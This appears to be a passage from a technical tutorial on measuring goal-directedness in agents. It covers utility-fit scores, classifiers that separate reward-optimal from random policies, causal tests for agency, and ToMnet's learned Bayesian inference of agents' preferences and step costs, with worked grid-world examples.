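The score for the true reward roughly halves, although it rises slightly at the end. Achieving an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it, because many different policies achieve it. For instance, if two of four actions are equally good, an optimal agent's choice adds at most ln 2 to the score, compared with ln 4 when only one action is best.

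The score for the best utility stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the true reward does. An observer who took the best-fitting utility as the agent's goal would therefore conclude that the agent with four goal squares wants only the nearest ones. The search does not always find the best utility function, since the one it found in the first row scores worse than the true reward.

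### Sampling policies from random rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't look for a utility function at all. They ask how likely a policy is to turn up when someone draws a random reward function and computes an optimal policy for it, compared with drawing a policy at random:

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

In a world of two neighbouring cells, the agent can stay or cross in each cell, so there are four policies. If each cell gets a random reward, the best policy is to go to the better cell and stay there. Two of the four policies do this, one for each cell, and each is optimal half the time. A random draw picks each policy a quarter of the time, so these two have G = (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. "Always stay" and "always cross" are never optimal, so they have G = 0.

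Larger environments have too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of policies in the two ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, Bayes' rule gives G = p/(1 − p). A policy with p = 0.9 would have G = 9.

They generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions, where every state had an action that leaves the agent in place. For half of the environments, they placed random rewards on a random number of the moves between states and solved for the best policy. They gave the other half random policies. The classifier was not given the rewards. Its inputs were features such as whether the policy stays forever in some state, how many other states can be reached from the states it visits, and how many steps it takes to settle into a loop.

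Staying put was the most useful feature. Policies computed from rewards stayed put in fewer states and passed through states with more ways out, which makes sense if they travel to a good place before settling. Combining features raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a neural network did only slightly better than logistic regression.

The method works only in environments with some structure. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024), an earlier account of the work, also reports tests in environments with completely random transitions. For 10,000 reward functions drawn in one of these environments, no optimal policy came up more than three times. Optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones, so the classifier had little to learn.

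A harder test used Taxi, a game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger in a grid. The classifiers had to separate policies trained on sparse rewards, which are near zero in 99% of states, from policies trained on rewards in every state, and they did this well. Xu and Rivera then tested them on policies trained on the game's normal reward, and on copies of those policies with 70 to 80 actions changed so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers gave the broken copies about the same rating as the originals. Xu and Rivera count this as evidence that the classifiers had learned something like how often a policy stays in the same state.

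In the two-cell example, a classifier of that kind would not flag "always cross", since that policy never stays put. But an agent that crosses back and forth forever can't be heading for either cell. A commenter on the earlier account proposed testing for this by checking whether states can be assigned values, with no reward until some distant goal, so that every move in a policy leads to a better state. "Always cross" fails this test because crossing from A to B requires B to be better than A, and crossing back requires the opposite.

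Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama 2 7B on maths problems. To imitate dense and sparse rewards, they gave some copies feedback on every token (a word or part of one) and others feedback on one random token per text. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activations could identify the densely trained ones with more than 70% accuracy on a different set of problems. This shows that the density of feedback has a detectable effect on a model's activations, but drawing conclusions about the model's goals requires a further argument.

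### What a score depends on

Recorded paths alone aren't enough to compute MacDermott and colleagues' score. An observer can use them to estimate how the agent behaves, but also needs to know how other policies would perform in the same environment. This is easy to work out in a grid with known rules. Elsewhere, it requires a simulator or permission to experiment, and the computation may be impractical when there are many states.

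The choice of variables matters more. Suppose an agent keeps going round a loop of four cells, as the triangle in the balloon grid might have done. A utility function that depends only on the agent's cell can explain why it stays on the loop, but not why it keeps going the same way round, so each move adds at most about ln 2 to the score. If the utility function can also depend on the agent's actions, the goal "keep turning clockwise" predicts every move, and each one adds ln 4. With a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions.

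MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the utility function. That only partly helps, because 25 moves at ln 2 each still favour pursuit over chance by more than 30 million to one. The balloon test classified circling as the work of a device, but a score that compares pursuit only with a random walk cannot. The opposite error occurs when an agent scores low because it pursues something the observer didn't think to measure. A low score may also reflect a lack of ability, which *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses separately.

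The score also applies only to the situations the agent was in, so it can't distinguish the orange-seeker from the random right-mover in the earlier corridor unless someone swaps the objects. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to trained agents, placing them in unfamiliar environments with two objects to see which one they prefer.

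MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can have very different scores. If only their first moves differ, those moves may take them to different parts of the grid, where one has a clear goal to pursue and the other doesn't.

### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

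Their mouse stands in the middle of three icy squares. It moves the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, and the mouse chooses a direction without seeing it. Going right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with a probability of 0.3. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, it chose its direction because of where the cheese was. It should also switch if the cheese is still on the right 90% of the time but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way.

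The test can also identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to care about the ice, because its own position mattered only as a means to the cheese. It is hard to distinguish means from goals with MacDermott and colleagues' score. They prove that if an agent's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the outcome.

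A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the causal test, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this example to criticize the test by Orseau and colleagues, which is based only on what a system actually does and so might classify the rock as an agent. A thermostat also fails the causal test, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so the thermostat together with its design process passes.

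The same goes for most agents trained by reinforcement learning. The policy stops changing once training ends, so it generally fails the test, while the training process passes. This is awkward for an observer in a grid world, who usually wants to know about the policy. A planner that reruns value iteration whenever the grid changes would pass on its own, but a table of its moves would not.

The test also depends on how the researcher describes the situation. Kenton and colleagues separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and define an agent as something that responds to changes in mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing settles which variables are mechanisms. In their example, a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes there. The causal test finds no agent when they treat the cheese's position as an ordinary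 variable, but it finds one when they redraw the same situation with mechanisms. In *Discovering Agents*, DeepMind's summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the choice of variables.

The two approaches could be combined. MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing their score in deliberately altered environments as well as the original one, though they haven't tried it. This would still measure how goal-directed a policy is, and would add the causal test's protection against policies that only look goal-directed by accident.

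### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard think that no refinement of this kind will make goal-directedness an objective quantity. Some of their examples are weak objections to the score. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They correctly argue that random movement is then indistinguishable from optimal movement, but the score is zero, since every policy earns the same utility and the soft-optimal policy is uniform for any β. The score is also zero in their example of a mouse in a grid without cheese. They reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues would say that the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence for or against goal-directedness.

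Their argument about how goals are described is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can distinguish some of these goals by changing the grid, for example by swapping one cheese for another. But whatever the result, a more detailed description of the goal would also fit, and no experiment rules out all such descriptions. CliffWorld has the same problem on a small scale, since the agent with four goal squares scores almost twice as high for a goal narrower than its real one.

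The score assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't react to its plans. This assumption fails if two mice compete for the cheese and move at the same time, because the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Methods from game theory can handle this circularity, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for it to be recognisable from the weights. They concede that the classifiers' own biases could explain the failure, but point out that both kinds failed in the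 same way. Even so, one pair of artificial tasks is weak evidence for a claim about goals in general. Xu and Rivera's classifiers had more success, but they worked from policies and activations rather than raw weights.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their modelling assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions fit. This is close to what MacDermott and colleagues claim. They take from Dennett the idea that a goal is worth ascribing when it helps to predict behaviour, and they describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Two observers who use the same grid, variables and class of utility functions will get the same score for the same policy, but they may still disagree about whether those were the right variables, as Abel and colleagues would expect.

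## A neural observer trained on random agents

Every test so far that separates goal-seekers from other systems required a researcher to write down the possible goals, devices or utility functions, or to generate examples of each kind. Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet, the founding example of a learned observer, to learn what agents are like by watching many of them. The simplest ToMnet experiment uses random agents. A short formula gives the best possible predictions for these agents, so anyone can check how close the network's predictions come to them.

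### One training encounter

ToMnet trains on a long series of encounters with individual agents. In each one, the training program picks an agent from a population and gives the network records of a few of the agent's past episodes, without a label identifying the agent. The network then receives a new grid, sometimes with the first part of the agent's path through it, and predicts what the agent will do. The program compares the prediction with what the agent did and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. When there are no past episodes, the network can rely only on what the agents in the population have in common.

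ToMnet has three parts. The character net turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds these lists together. The total is the character embedding, which summarises what the past episodes reveal about the agent. The mental-state net reads the current episode up to the present step, along with the character embedding, and produces a summary of the agent's state of mind at that moment. The prediction net takes both summaries and the current state of the grid, and makes up to three predictions:

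- the probability of each possible next action
- the probability, for each object, that the agent will have taken it by the end of the episode
- the share of its remaining time that the agent will spend in each cell, with later steps counting for less

The third prediction is the successor representation, which is each cell's share of the agent's discounted visits. Suppose an agent is in cell A, then moves to B and C, where the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.5, the three visits have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the cells' shares are 57%, 29% and 14%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shares are almost equal. ToMnet predicts these shares for discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, so it has to predict both where the agent is about to go and where it will go later.

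Each prediction has its own loss, a number that training tries to make small. For the next action, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the action the agent took. The loss is 0.04 if p was 0.96, and 4.6 if p was 0.01. For the objects, the loss is the sum of −ln p over all objects, where p is now the probability that the network gave to what happened to each object (taken or not taken). For the positions, the loss is −Σ S(s) ln Ŝ(s), where S(s) is the actual share of cell s and Ŝ(s) is the predicted share. The three losses have equal weight, and the program trains all parts of the network together.

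These targets are all observable behavior. By contrast, the network in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) learns from labels for intentions that a researcher defined in advance, such as picking up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked.

### Why training leads to Bayesian predictions

Minimising the loss moves the network's predictions towards those of Bayes' rule, even though the training procedure doesn't explicitly use the rule. Suppose that 96% of the agents that stepped left in their one past episode step left again. The network can't distinguish between these agents, so it must give them all the same probability q of stepping left. If we count only "left" and "not left", its average loss is −0.96 ln q − 0.04 ln(1 − q), which is 0.193 at q = 0.90, 0.168 at q = 0.96 and 0.194 at q = 0.99. The best prediction is the true frequency, which is also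 what Bayes' rule gives an observer who knows the population.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) give the general argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. If a program draws a hidden source from a population and then draws data from that source, the Bayesian predictor has the lowest average loss. It weights each possible source by its posterior probability, with the population serving as the prior. Rabinowitz, a co-author, had already made this connection with his colleagues in the ToMnet study. They described the network's weights as a general theory of mind, corresponding to a prior, and the summary of a particular agent as an agent-specific theory of mind, corresponding to a posterior.

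This kind of training is meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn about new agents. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the embeddings store what the network learns about a new agent. The inference is also amortised, meaning that most of the computation happens during training. For a new agent, ToMnet runs the agent's data through the network once, without the repeated planning that Bayesian IRL needs.

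Training ToMnet takes a lot of data. Rabinowitz and colleagues used 640,000 encounters for random agents (40,000 batches of 16) and 32 million for each of the other experiments (2 million batches of 16). Mao and colleagues report Jara-Ettinger's objection that an infant who learned goal inference this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day for six months. The objection counts against ToMnet as an account of how children learn, but not against its use as an observer, since a designer can train the network once and then use it on any number of agents.

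Ortega and colleagues also assume that the network can represent the Bayesian predictor and that training finds it. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this on ten prediction tasks with known optimal answers. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. After training, the networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones. Mikulik and colleagues caution that training may not find the optimal solution in more complex tasks, where researchers usually can't calculate that solution for comparison.

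### Agents drawn from a Dirichlet distribution

The random agents provide a similar check for ToMnet. Each has five fixed action probabilities, which Rabinowitz and colleagues drew from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. Its parameter α sets how uneven the lists tend to be, and agents drawn with the same α form a species. When α = 0.01, nearly every agent takes one action almost all the time. When α = 3, most action probabilities lie between about 0.1 and 0.3.

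For each species, they drew 1,000 agents and trained a separate ToMnet on them. The network received between 0 and 10 past episodes, each cut down to a single state and the action the agent took there, then predicted the agent's first action in a new grid. Since the current episode had no earlier steps, they left out the mental-state net. They trained the network only to predict the next action.

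The exact Bayesian answer takes two steps. The Dirichlet prior gives a list of probabilities π a density proportional to the product of π_a^(α − 1) over the five actions. Seeing each action n_a times multiplies this by the product of π_a^(n_a), which gives another Dirichlet distribution with α + n_a in place of α. The average probability of an action under this new distribution is

P(next action is a) = (n_a + α) / (N + 5α)

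where N is the total number of observed actions. In effect, the observer starts as if it had already seen each action α times. With α = 3 it starts with 15 imaginary observations, which outweigh ten real ones. With α = 0.01 it starts with a twentieth of one observation, so the first real action almost settles the matter.

| Observations, all of the same action | Probability of a repeat, α = 0.01 | Probability of a repeat, α = 3 |
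|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

Rabinowitz and colleagues compared ToMnet's predictions with this formula after 0, 1 and 5 identical actions, and found them close to the Bayesian curves for each species. They consider this unsurprising given earlier work on meta-learning. But the result shows that the same network, with no change to its design, can make confident predictions after one action or remain uncertain after five, depending on which agents it trained on.

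The formula depends only on the five counts, not on the order of the actions or the grids where the agent took them. For this experiment, the character net had to compress what it saw into a two-number embedding. These embeddings spread out in different directions according to which actions the agents had taken. Ortega and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small network trained to predict tosses of a biased coin. Its memory states formed a lattice much like the one a Bayesian observer would use to count heads and tails.

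Learned summaries can also contain more than the counts. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their networks were in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, although a Bayesian observer treats the two sequences alike. The difference is harmless as long as the predictions are the same.

Losing the counts would make the predictions worse. *ToMCAT* (2025), a later system for modelling teammates, uses a character net like ToMnet's but averages over the past episodes instead of adding them, and ten identical contributions have the same average as one. With single-step episodes like these, such a network would have to give the same probability of another step to the left after one step to the left as after ten. For α = 3, the correct probabilities are 0.25 and 0.52.

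### Two species in one population

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet on a mixture of the species with α = 0.01 and α = 3. This network has to infer both an agent's species and how that particular agent tends to act.

Suppose both species are equally common. The first action says nothing about the species, because every action has an average probability of 1/5 in both. The second action does. If the agent repeats itself, the probability of that was 0.96 for the near-deterministic species and 0.25 for the other one, so the probability of the near-deterministic species rises to

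0.96 / (0.96 + 0.25) ≈ 79%

After a third identical action it is 93%. If the second action differs from the first, the probability falls to about 5%.

The observer's prediction averages over the two species. After one step left, it gives another step left a probability of 0.61, halfway between the values for the two species, 0.96 and 0.25. After two steps left, the probability rises to 0.84. Neither single-species observer's prediction would change this much between the first step and the second.

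According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, the ToMnet trained on the mixture learned to model two kinds of agent and adjusted its predictions to the kind it was observing. They gave it no species labels, but training on actions was enough because an agent's species helps to predict its next action.

### Meeting an unfamiliar species

Rabinowitz and colleagues found that each ToMnet predicted actions less well for other species than for the one it was trained on. The Bayesian formula shows how much the wrong prior can worsen predictions. The table gives the average loss, −ln p, for ideal observers that have seen one action. Assigning equal probability to all five actions would give a loss of ln 5, or 1.61.

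| Agent's species | Observer expects α = 0.01 | Observer expects α = 3 | Observer expects either equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.40 | 0.57 |
| α = 3 | 3.50 | 1.60 | 1.86 |

Training an observer on consistent agents and testing it on erratic ones is the worse of the two mistakes, because its predictions are then far worse than guessing. After seeing an erratic agent step left once, it gives each of the other four actions a probability of just under 1%, but the agent takes one of them three times out of four. An observer trained on erratic agents is slow to recognise a consistent one, but it still does better than guessing.

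More data corrects this only slowly. After ten observations of an erratic agent, the observer with α = 0.01 still has an average loss of about 2.0, because it gives any action it hasn't yet seen a probability of only one in a thousand. An observer trained on both species avoids the worst errors but predicts each species somewhat less accurately.

The designer's choice of training agents therefore plays the same role as the prior in a hand-written Bayesian model, but it is harder to inspect because nobody writes the prior down as a formula.

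### What a finite population teaches

A network trained on 1,000 agents could learn the prior that every agent is one of those 1,000, or the prior that an agent can have any list of probabilities the Dirichlet distribution might produce. The first prior fits the training data better, but the second is correct for new agents.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice in transformers, the type of network used in language models. One task was to predict the next ball drawn from an urn, where the proportions of the different balls came from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1. Apart from the grid, this is the same problem as predicting a random agent.

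Networks trained on a few urns behaved as if no others existed, while those trained on many behaved as if they had learned the Dirichlet distribution. Networks trained on an intermediate number started out closer to the general solution and switched to memorising as training went on.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between simplicity and fit. Memorising requires a longer description, because it has to include every urn, but its better fit counts for more as training continues. The delay before the switch grows faster than the number of urns.

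In the ToMnet experiment, the two priors would probably give similar predictions for most agents, because about 200 of the 1,000 near-deterministic agents would favour each action. ToMnet's close match to the Bayesian curves therefore doesn't show which prior it learned, though this matters little for new agents of the same species. With only ten training agents, by contrast, there would be an 11% chance that none favoured a given action, such as staying still, and a network that had memorised the ten would be badly wrong about a new agent that did.

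Two populations of agents can match on a few predictions but differ widely on others. Suppose 15 agents in 16 choose evenly among the five actions and the other always repeats one favourite action. After one action, the probability of a repeat is 1/16 + 15/16 × 1/5 = 0.25, the same as for the species with α = 3. After five identical actions, it is 0.98, compared with 0.40 for that species. Testing only after one action would miss this difference, but Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested after five.

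Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, propose a way to look for the prior itself. They let a trained network generate a long sequence with no initial observations, feeding each prediction back in as if it were an observation, and record how often each symbol appears. The frequencies from many such sequences form a sample from the network's prior. If the sequences start from real observations, the frequencies form a sample from its posterior.

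In Aswadi and colleagues' version of the urn task, which has 12 symbols, a transformer trained on eight urns had a prior that matched those eight. As the number of training urns grew, the posterior moved towards the one the Dirichlet prior would give. Comparing next-symbol predictions on the same short sequences didn't show this change. The method relies on the order of the symbols ceasing to matter in the long run, which they say is hard to verify for a trained network.

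### Random and goal-directed agents had separate runs

These experiments don't test whether ToMnet can tell a random agent from a goal-directed one, because the mixed population contained only random agents, of two species. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained other ToMnets on agents that plan their way to an object.

Training only on random agents doesn't teach a network to use the walls and objects it sees, because they never affected what those agents did. Suppose the network then observes an agent that always heads for the orange object. In ten past grids, the orange object lay in various directions, and the agent stepped left three times, up three times, down twice and right twice. With α = 3, the formula gives a step left in the next grid a probability of 6/25, or 0.24, wherever the orange object is. The ideal observer for the mixed population would assign this agent to the erratic species,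 although someone who knew its goal could predict most of its moves.

The device hypothesis in the balloon test uses the same formula within each context, with α = 1 and four actions, but that test also compares it with an agent hypothesis. ToMnet could learn to make a similar comparison if a single network were trained on both random and goal-directed agents. The proportions in the training population would set the prior. If one agent in ten were random, the ideal observer would start with odds of nine to one that a new agent had a goal. The network would still output only predictions about behaviour, so the experimenter would have to infer how the network classified the agent from those predictions or from the character embedding.

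## Inferring preferred objects and step costs together

The random agents ignored the objects in their grids, so their movements revealed no preferences for ToMnet to learn. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet on agents that see the whole grid and plan a path to an object. These agents differ in which object they prefer and, in one version of the experiment, in their step cost, the penalty for each move. In that version, ToMnet has to infer both from the same path, and an agent that takes the nearest object may prefer that object or may just have a high step cost.

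### Agents with one favourite

The grids and penalties were the same as in the opening example, and the agents planned by value iteration without discounting. If an agent took no object, the episode ended after 31 steps.

Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's four rewards from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, the same setting that made some of the random agents nearly deterministic. Here it gives almost every agent one favourite object. The rewards add up to 1, and for about 87% of agents the favourite is worth more than 0.99. So the observer mostly has to pick one object out of four, which is much easier than estimating four numbers.

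In the first version of the experiment, ToMnet received one complete past episode and then predicted what the agent would do from the start of a new grid. Its predictions of the agent's next action, the object it would take and the cells it would visit all matched the agent's behaviour qualitatively. The task is fairly easy, since the object at the end of the past episode is nearly always the favourite. Using eight numbers instead of two for the character embedding made no substantial difference, probably because there was so little to store.

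The second version was harder because ToMnet received only a single state and action from each of up to ten past grids, so it usually couldn't see which object the agent went on to take. Suppose green lies straight to the agent's left, orange up and to the left, pink straight up and blue to the right, and the agent steps left. An agent that wants green always makes this move, one that wants orange makes it half the time, and the other two never do. If all four favourites were equally likely beforehand, green has a probability of two thirds after the step and orange one third. A snapshot from another grid, with green and orange on opposite sides of the agent, would show which of the two it wants.

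When several paths to an object are equally short, an agent's first move may give no information about which object it prefers. For example, if the green and orange objects both lie up and to the left across open ground, the agent steps up half the time and left half the time, whichever one it wants.

ToMnet's predictions improved as it received more snapshots. Even with no snapshots, its predictions were better than chance, because all the agents behave alike in some places. For example, agents move out of corners, and if they can reach only one object, they take it.

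Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted the two-number embeddings of 100 agents and coloured each point by the agent's favourite object. The colours separated clearly, and the agents for which ToMnet had no snapshots were in the centre. ToMnet had never received the rewards as labels, but one of its training targets was the object an agent takes, which is nearly always its favourite. The embeddings still revealed the favourites when ToMnet had to predict only the next action. This is better evidence that learning to predict moves led the network to infer preferences.

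### When a detour pays

As in the corridor example, a detour is worthwhile for these agents when the difference in reward is greater than the step cost times the number of extra steps. At a step cost of 0.01, a ten-step detour is worthwhile if the difference is more than 0.1. For nearly all of these agents, the reward for their favourite object exceeds every other reward by much more than that, so they go to the favourite wherever it is.

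The small penalty of 0.01 per step also limits what the observer can learn. Across open ground, no two cells of an 11 × 11 grid are more than 20 steps apart, so choosing one object over another adds at most 19 steps, or a penalty of 0.19. An agent that values orange at 0.6 and green at 0.4 would therefore choose orange every time, just like an agent that values them at 0.99 and 0.01. The observer could tell the two agents apart only if walls forced a longer detour. The observer can therefore learn little more from the agents' choices than which object they like best, although Rabinowitz and colleagues describe ToMnet as effectively doing inverse reinforcement learning from a few examples.

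In the third version, one agent in five had a step cost of 0.5. These agents take the nearest object unless another object is only one step further away and its reward is more than 0.5 higher.

The same behaviour has another description. If we divide all of a high-cost agent's rewards and costs by 50, its best plan doesn't change, but it now has a step cost of 0.01 and a favourite worth at most 0.02. An agent that finds walking very expensive therefore behaves exactly like one that hardly cares which object it gets. The observer can tell them apart only if it knows the scale of the rewards, which Rabinowitz and colleagues fixed by making them add up to 1. (These agents always take a best action, so the confusion between step cost and the rationality parameter β doesn't arise.)

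### A visit to the nearest object

We can work out what an ideal observer would conclude about this mixed population if we assume that the nearest object in every grid is more than two steps closer than any other, and that low-cost agents always go to their favourite, which is equally likely to be any of the four. Before seeing anything, the observer gives the high-cost type a probability of 20%.

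Suppose the agent walks past the nearest object to take orange. A high-cost agent would never do this, so the agent is a low-cost one whose favourite is orange. If instead it takes green, and green is the nearest object, a high-cost agent was certain to do that and a low-cost agent had one chance in four. The probability of a high-cost agent is then

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/4) = 50%

Suppose the agent takes green again in a second grid, where green is again the nearest object. A high-cost agent would certainly do this, but so would a low-cost agent that likes green, the only kind of low-cost agent not already ruled out. The probability therefore stays at 50%, and a hundred more grids like these would not change it.

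| What the observer has seen | Probability of a high-cost agent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| The agent takes a distant object | 0% |
| It takes green, the nearest object | 50% |
| It takes green twice, nearest both times | 50% |
| It takes green when nearest, then green when distant | 0% |
| It takes green when nearest, then orange when nearest | 100% |

In random grids, the uncertainty rarely lasts long. Two episodes are enough to identify a low-cost agent 15 times in 16 and a high-cost agent three times in four. A low-cost agent leaves doubt only if its favourite is the nearest object both times. But the observer won't learn what a high-cost agent likes, however many of these grids it sees. It would need a grid where two objects are about equally near.

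ToMnet also learned to distinguish the two types from a single episode. After an agent took a long path to orange, ToMnet, like the ideal observer, predicted that the agent would go to orange from any starting cell in a new grid. After an agent took the shortest path to green, ToMnet predicted that the agent would generally take whichever object was nearby.

The ideal observer would be less certain in the second case. It would give green and the nearest object a probability of 50% each if green is far away in the new grid. Rabinowitz and colleagues present ToMnet's predictions as maps of the most probable object for each starting cell, which look the same whether the nearest object has a probability of 51% or 95%. So the maps show that ToMnet makes the right kind of inference from a short walk, but they are a weaker test than the earlier comparison with the exact formula for random agents.

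The 50% also depends on how common high-cost agents are. A visit to the nearest object would raise the probability that an agent is high-cost to only about 17% if such agents made up 5% of the population, and to 80% if they made up half. For ToMnet, this prior comes from the mixture of agents it trained on.

### Taking an object to end the episode

An agent can also take an object other than the one it prefers. In one test grid, walls closed off a chamber containing only the blue object. ToMnet had inferred from past snapshots that the agent preferred pink, but predicted that the agent would take blue if it started inside the chamber. Rabinowitz and colleagues explain that taking blue ends the episode as soon as possible and so avoids further penalties. If blue is three steps away, the penalties total 0.03 for reaching it and 0.31 for waiting until the time limit.

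The episode contains no evidence about this agent's preferences, because an agent with any other favourite would have done the same. An observer that treated every choice as a preference would wrongly conclude that the agent likes blue. Agents with high step costs also choose objects regardless of their favourite, even in open grids, just as the agent in the corridor took green to avoid further step costs.

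Taking an unwanted object only makes sense because it stops the step costs. For the same reason, adding a constant to the reward for every step can change what an agent does. Suppose orange is worth 0.9 and is ten steps away, and green is worth 0.1 and is two steps away. Going to orange gives the higher total reward if each step costs less than 0.1, but going to green does if each step costs more.

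| Added to each step | Reward per step | Total for orange | Total for green | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 0.80 | 0.08 | Go to orange |
| −0.49 | −0.50 | −4.10 | −0.90 | Go to green |
| +0.02 | +0.01 | 1.00 | 0.12 | Put off ending the episode |

In the last row, every step is a small gain. With a limit of 31 steps, the agent does best by wandering and then stepping onto orange on the last step, for a total of 1.21. With no limit and no discounting, it would never take an object.

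In a task that never ends, the constant has no effect. If the agent receives an extra k on every turn forever, the discounted value of every plan changes by

k + γk + γ²k + … = k / (1 − γ)

If the episode never ends and γ = 0.9, adding −0.49 to the reward on each turn lowers the value of every plan by 4.9, so the best plan stays the same. If reaching an object ends the episode after T steps, adding a constant k to each step's reward changes a plan's value by kT without discounting, or by k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) with discounting. Both amounts depend on T, so the constant can favour shorter or longer plans, depending on its sign.

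The two types of agent in the third experiment differ by such a constant, −0.49 per move. If the agents could stay on an object forever, collecting its reward and incurring the step cost on every turn, the two types would behave identically, and no observer could distinguish them by their movements.

The constant is also a problem when researchers learn rewards from data that don't determine it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines programs that learn a score for each action from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how well the scores fit the preferences. But if the scores are used as rewards in tasks of varying length, the constant can determine whether the agent tries to finish. One remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a state where the agent stays forever and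 receives zero reward. Including this state in training gives finishing a fixed value, so the program can learn the value of continuing relative to it.

A Bayesian observer can assign probability to both explanations of an ending. In a nine-cell grid from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an expert heads for the top right corner, where the episode ends. The posterior gives weight to rewards that make the corner attractive and also to rewards that make the other cells unpleasant, so that the corner is just a way out. The posterior is less uncertain about an obstacle that the expert avoids, with nearly all its probability on that cell being worse than the two below it. A second exit closer to the start would help distinguish the two explanations of the corner, because an agent that only wanted to leave would use it, while one that liked the corner enough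 would still go there.

### The naive utility calculus

People also seem to separate costs from rewards when they watch others. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that people, including young children, understand one another by assuming that others maximise reward minus cost, which is the assumption the title names. They also note that utility theory often fails to predict what people actually do.

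Unlike ToMnet's agents, their agents can do nothing at no cost. An agent refuses a plan that costs more than its reward, even if it is the only plan available, so a refusal can be as informative as an action. For example, suppose the observer knows only that a reward lies between 0 and 1. If the agent refuses a plan to reach it that has a known cost of 0.5, the observer can infer that the reward is at most 0.5.

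| Cost of getting it | Reward if the agent goes | Reward if the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 |

An observer can infer that a reward is high if an agent goes to a lot of trouble to get it, and low if the agent refuses to go to even a little trouble. If the agent goes to only a little trouble, or refuses to go to a lot, a wide range of rewards remains possible. In ToMnet's grids, the observer could never see an agent refuse to go to a little trouble, because an agent that stood still was still penalized at every step.

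The same reasoning works in reverse when the observer knows the rewards and has to infer the costs. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2015), in *Children’s understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*, tested both directions in four experiments with 96 children aged five and six. In one, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but chose cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet took each treat once, so counting its choices would have shown no preference, but the children recognised that it preferred crackers. Its choice at equal distances shows this preference, which was too weak to be worth the extra effort when the crackers were farther away.

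In another experiment, the cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one. One puppet liked crackers better and the other liked both treats equally, and both took the cookies. When the experimenters asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children chose the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb. By the detour rule, that puppet's cost of climbing must be greater than the difference between its rewards for crackers and cookies. For the puppet with no preference, the difference is zero, so taking the cookies is no evidence about whether it can climb.

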